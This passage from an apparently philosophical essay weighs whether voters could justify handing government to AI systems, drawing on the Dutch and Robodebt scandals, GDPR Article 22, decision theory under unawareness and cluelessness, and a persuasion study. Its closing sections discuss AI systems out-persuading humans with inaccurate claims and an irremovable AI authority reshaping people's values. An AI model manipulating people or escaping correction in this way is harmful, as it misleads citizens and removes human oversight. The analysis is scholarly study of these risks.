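So a careful reader could have identified the worst features of both schemes in advance. Someone in Australia did, but it made no difference for nearly five years. Secrecy made things worse, because parents could not see the Dutch program's indicators and Robodebt's debtors could not see the legal advice. The table also leaves out that judges would side with officials, which seems foreseeable only in hindsight. The highest Dutch administrative court approved the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, and later admitted that it had done so for too long.

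Both schemes ended because journalists, lawyers, members of parliament and the victims kept pressing people who could lose a case or an election. Nobody would have that kind of power over a government of AI systems after a handover.

### An AI "minister" and a right to a human decision

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and free them of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people obtain documents. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, although the title suggests a transfer of authority. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. In December 2025 a court put the heads of the state agency that had developed Diella under house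 arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged public contracts.

Diella is therefore a weak example of AI rule. A prime minister introduced it and can withdraw it, so people can take back whatever they have handed over. The investigation is more instructive, because a system without greed can still produce corrupt results if people choose the data, write the criteria and maintain the software, as Sparks and Jayaram's bank example suggests.

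Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

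The Court of Justice of the European Union has read Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's automated score counts as a decision in itself if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that people can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Lawmakers have since moved to loosen the rules. Britain replaced its version of the article with more permissive provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear when companies may automate decisions. The existing EU wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member governments adopt a change.

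Article 22 would not prevent a handover. It protects individuals from particular decisions, so it does not cover a law or a declaration of war. A parliament can also authorise automated decisions by statute. Nor does the article cover decisions that an official genuinely makes after a computer's warning. The Dutch program only selected cases, and the staff who examined them did the damage. Danaher foresaw part of this problem, which is that a person who cannot understand a system's output is poorly equipped to overrule it, even if the law requires her to review it.

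### Forecasts that justice still needs

Judging a handover by justice rather than welfare avoids forecasting only if the objection concerns the terms of the handover. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats reasons, public participation and review as requirements on a par with accuracy. A right of appeal is one of the terms, but whether appeals would work is a prediction. Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme had reviews and a tribunal, yet the government kept claiming the debts after losing tribunal cases.

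Whether an AI system would judge better than people is also a prediction, and the two predictions affect each other. Suppose officials decide a million benefit claims a year and get 4% of them wrong, and appeals correct half of the errors, leaving 20,000 people with wrong decisions. An AI system that got only 3% wrong would make 30,000 errors, so it would leave fewer people wronged only if appeals corrected more than a third of them. If people trusted the system so much that appeals corrected only a tenth, 27,000 people would be left with wrong decisions, even though the system made fewer errors than the officials. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) considers AI tools that replace judges instead of assisting them. In that case, the appeal might go to another AI system prone to the same errors.

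A voter could treat a small chance of unjust convictions like any other risk of violating a right, though she would then have to decide how much risk to accept. Her idea of justice could also depend on the phenomenal value of AI rule. Sparks and Jayaram admit some discomfort with a machine deciding someone's immigration status, and suggest that freedom or equality might require valuable relationships with those in power. If she objects that pleading with a machine would feel humiliating, she is relying on an experience that few people have had, but she doesn't need that experience to object that nobody who decided her case would be answerable to her.

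How much of this matters depends on her theory of authority. If Christiano is right, a permanent loss of everyone's political say is an injustice that she can see in the law itself, so she can oppose it without a forecast. If Arneson is right, the loss is unjust only if it leads to worse results, so she needs forecasts to judge it. She may be unsure which of them is right, and later generations may understand justice differently from both.

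A trial could replace some of the forecasts with evidence. For example, a city could let an AI system decide parking appeals for two years and publish its error rate and the share of errors that people got overturned. The error rate might be a fair guide to how the system would judge similar cases later. The share overturned would be a poorer guide to how often people could get errors corrected after a handover, because the officials running the trial would know that voters could remove them for ignoring complaints.

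## Outcomes nobody has thought of and standards that may change

A trial of AI parking appeals can measure the error rate because somebody thought to count errors, but it cannot measure an effect that nobody on the city council imagined. Similarly, a voter who lists the gains and losses of a handover can weigh only the ones she has thought of.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness, or unawareness. Their main example is a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on paying people to uproot it by hand. She doesn't know whether the moth will eat the cactus, but she can give each possibility a probability, so this is only which-ignorance. She hasn't thought of the possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so her calculation gives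 that outcome no probability or value. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it destroyed the cactus, but the cane toads that Queensland imported in the 1930s to eat beetles became a pest.

Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could include it in her decision without more evidence or reflection. So someone choosing between renting and buying is unaware that the landlord might sell the flat if this has slipped her mind. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 were probably right to build it, but they were unaware of one of the best reasons for doing so, because hardly anyone then knew that burning coal would warm the planet. People can therefore be unaware of good outcomes as well as bad ones.

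### Paul's problem as unawareness

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, think that unawareness is also the best explanation of what is unusual about Paul's cases. They consider it ordinary not to know which experience will follow, or to be unable to give precise probabilities, but more radical not to know what the possible experiences are. For example, a new mother may discover a kind of tiredness she had never thought of, in which she can still function fairly well. She may also find that how much she enjoys company now depends on how sociable her child is.

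The explanation does not fit Mary perfectly. She knows that people see red, so "seeing red" is on her list even though she doesn't know what it is like. Steele and Stefánsson could answer that her entry is too coarse, since it leaves out the features that will matter to her once she sees the colour. They also accept that any novel course of action can involve unawareness, whether or not it involves new feelings, so the problem extends well beyond Paul's examples to decisions such as a handover.

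Unlike Paul, they deny that unawareness makes rational choice impossible. A person who suspects that her list of outcomes is incomplete can add a "catch-all" entry for whatever she has left out and give that entry as a whole a probability and a value.

### The unlisted 5%

Imagine a voter who has listed every outcome she can think of. On average, the listed outcomes make a handover 10 points better than refusing one. She is 95% confident that what happens will be something on her list, and she leaves 5% for the catch-all. If *u* is the average advantage of the handover when something unlisted happens, its expected advantage is

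0.95 × 10 + 0.05*u* = 9.5 + 0.05*u*

which is above zero only if *u* is better than −190. If she left 1% for the catch-all, the threshold would be −990, and if she left 20%, it would be −40.

If a catastrophe makes an outcome worse by 1,000 on the same scale, the unlisted cases average −190 when 19% of them are catastrophes that only a handover would bring and the other 81% make no difference. That average meets the threshold, so an overall chance of less than 1% of such a catastrophe is enough to cancel the advantage of 10 from the voter's list.

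Steele and Stefánsson describe a real decision with the same form. Solar radiation management would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and even its supporters admit that scientists cannot predict all the effects of using it worldwide. A policy-maker might prefer to use it given each outcome she can list and still decide against it because of outcomes she cannot list. If she had the voter's numbers, we could infer that she puts *u* below −190. But this is only what she must believe to be consistent, and she might have no good reason to believe it.

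Steele and Stefánsson suggest two places to look for a reason. One is the judgement of a more aware version of oneself, someone with the same preferences and beliefs who has also found out what was missing. If a would-be parent thinks there is a 60% chance that this person would value the unlisted part of parenthood at 20, and a 40% chance that she would value it at −10, she should now value it at

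0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 8

She can get some idea of these figures by watching people like her who have had children, but a voter can't do the same for a handover, because no one has lived through one.

The other place is the record of similar decisions. For environmental interventions, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose the rule that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower comparisons, so that someone changing careers might conclude that surprises are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. For a handover, the answer would depend on the comparison chosen. New medicines, new constitutions, introduced species and foreign conquests have all brought surprises, but not equally bad ones, and it is hard to say which of them a handover most resembles. The record also leaves out the worst cases, disasters that kill everyone, because nobody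 would be left to record them. It therefore cannot rule out an average below −190, and the voter would have little reason to be confident that *u* is better than that.

### Whether ignorance on both sides cancels

A supporter of the handover might say that unlisted outcomes are as likely to favour one option as the other. If so, *u* is zero and the handover scores 9.5 points higher. Philosophers have debated this argument under the name "cluelessness", the worry that we have no idea which of our acts will have the better consequences.

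James Lenman raised this worry in a 2000 article, and Greaves partly answers him in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose someone stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then delay other people by a few seconds, and as a result some of those people will conceive a different child that night. That child will do different things over a lifetime and have different descendants, so the effects don't die away like ripples on a pond, as some earlier philosophers had hoped they would.

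These effects don't reliably cancel out either. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each of which made the world better or worse by 1, the total would be about 80 away from zero on average. With a million effects, it would be about 800 away. The benefit to the old lady is tiny by comparison. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out better than walking past.

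Expected value is different because unforeseeable consequences need not affect the comparison. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but walking past might lead to one in an exactly matching way, and we have no reason to believe one story more than the other. If the two are equally probable, they cancel out, and the benefit to the old lady gives helping her the higher expected value.

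Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence does not favour any of them. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle gives a probability of one half that it is red, because it is either red or not. If you instead list ten colours, it gives one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true, because we reason this way about coins we have never seen tossed, and statisticians do so when interpreting medical trials. Such reasoning seems right for the old lady, where the two stories match in every detail.

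Other cases have no such match. Greaves calls them complex, and says they arise when we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects will be substantially better, other reasons to think they will be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, perhaps by more than one person for each child saved, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are different from each other, so they don't cancel as the two stories about the dictator do. Her other examples include a government's decision to go to war and a person's decision to have children.

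A handover is clearly a complex case. There is a reason to expect better surprises from an AI authority, since it might notice dangers that no human official would have thought of. But people could not easily remove it if a surprise turned out badly, which is a reason to expect worse ones. These reasons are not symmetric, so the voter cannot set *u* at zero merely because she has one on each side.

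She might instead admit a range of probabilities. Suppose that *u* could be anything from −400 to 100, depending on which reasonable probabilities she uses. The expected advantage of the handover then runs from −10.5 to 14.5. Greaves compares three rules for such cases. On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, so the voter may choose either. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any of them, so she may choose neither. On the third rule, it is indeterminate which option is permissible. Greaves finds the third rule the most promising account of why such decisions are so uncomfortable, but she also notes that people choose jobs and degree courses in the same position without much distress. That is less reassuring for an electorate making a choice it cannot take back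 than for a person choosing a degree.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she thinks. If so, unknown effects might not cancel out even in the case of the old lady, and supporting a handover would be even harder to justify.

### Suspending judgement

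DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the problem to impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone. They cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter to their choice, and DiGiovanni thinks their intuitions about which strategy is better overall cannot account precisely enough for what they haven't thought of. He therefore tries to extend expected value to include unawareness, but finds that strategies cannot be compared on that basis. He concludes that they should suspend judgement about which is better.

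DiGiovanni has since asked for criticism of the argument, in a 2026 summary also titled *Cluelessness*, and has received some. *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks where the line falls between understanding a decision well enough to trust one's best guess and understanding it too coarsely. This is a good question, but a critic of the handover can think that we understand a permanent change of government, with effects over centuries, too coarsely to trust our best guess without knowing exactly where the line is.

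*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* accepts that unknown outcomes may overturn our conclusions, but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions rather than with the welfare of the whole world. *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness* suggests that refraining from something intuitively evil needs much less justification than trying to do good. Both ideas support the voter who judges a handover by its terms, such as whether people could appeal or repeal it, because she can read those terms without completing her list. But if the terms were fair, she would have no obvious wrong to refrain from and would have to go back to the list.

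### Refusing is not a known quantity

The 5% is an objection to refusing the handover as well as to accepting it. When Steele and Stefánsson describe the decision to have a child, they include an entry for unlisted outcomes under both options, since a childless life can also bring surprises. Humans have a long record of governing, but not alongside AI systems that keep improving. A voter who refuses a handover is choosing that future, not the world as it was when she voted.

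Leaving this out can reverse the decision. Suppose the unlisted outcomes of a handover would on average leave people 300 points worse off than today. If the voter assumes refusal has no unlisted outcomes, *u* is −300, the expected advantage is 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, and she refuses. If she thinks the unlisted outcomes of continued human rule would on average leave people 150 points worse off than today, *u* is only −150, the expected advantage is 9.5 − 7.5 = 2, and she accepts.

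This is a good reason to fill in both entries, but it is no reason to fill them in with the same number. One difference between them is that people who refuse a handover can usually accept one later, while people who accept one cannot readily go back. Take the voter who puts *u* at −300, and suppose that waiting ten years would cost 1 point in delayed benefits but would bring half of the unlisted outcomes to light, and that people would then call off the handover whenever they found one. The chance that a handover would bring an unlisted outcome would fall from 5% to 2.5%, so the expected advantage of waiting would be

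9.5 − 1 − 0.025 × 300 = 1

which is better than handing over at once or refusing for good. The figures are favourable to waiting, however. Some effects of a handover might show themselves only after it happened, just as Paul's parents learn what parenthood is like only by becoming parents. And a society that waited would be exposed to the surprises of human rule for ten more years, including the danger that it would slide into dependence on AI without ever deciding to.

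### Judging by standards that will not last

Even with a complete list of outcomes, the voter would have to judge how good or bad each one was, and technology can change people's judgments. According to the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, it can do this by giving people new options, making some choices easier, altering who depends on whom, and changing how people see a situation. Mechanical ventilators, for example, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and doctors in the 1960s began to argue that such a patient was dead. In their work on technology's role in moral revolutions, Jeroen Hopster and his colleagues discuss the contraceptive pill's effect on sexual morality.

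A handover could have effects of this kind. After forty years under it, people might see voting as we see trial by combat, as a strange way to settle something important. Or they might value human judgement far more than we do, having lost it. So a handover that looked like a mistake beforehand might look right afterwards, or the reverse. If it is worth −20 by present standards and 30 by later ones, its weighted value is positive only if the later standards get more than 40% of the weight.

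Steele and Stefánsson propose that a person should defer to her later values only to the extent that they come from greater awareness, and not from some other change that makes her judgement worse. This rule could be extended to a society. Few people would now want to judge slavery by the standards of 1700, because we think that later generations understood something that slave-owners did not. But someone has to decide beforehand which changes would count as greater understanding, and she can use only the standards she has at the time. Keeping a human government wouldn't avoid this problem, since AI systems could change what people value under one too.

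### What the persuasion experiments measured

Whether an AI authority could cause such a change by talking to people is partly an empirical question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of people the researchers tested.

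| Human persuaders | Extra shift produced by AI, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Debaters who practised against the AI system that had beaten them were still 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI system write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In the remaining experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI system raised the average gift by about 21p and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

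These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

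The study is strong evidence that AI systems can change what people say about a policy for a while, at least among people who agreed to take part, but not that they can change lasting values. A person can shift 13 points on a tax or a transport scheme and still care about the same things. The conversations were also between strangers and typically lasted about 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effects. The fact that the effects faded is therefore only limited reassurance about an authority that could talk to people every day from childhood.

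A smaller finding bears more directly on the rule about deferring to greater awareness. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner made inaccurate claims, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People whose values had changed under AI rule might likewise sincerely report that they now understood something their grandparents had missed, even if what they had learned was false.
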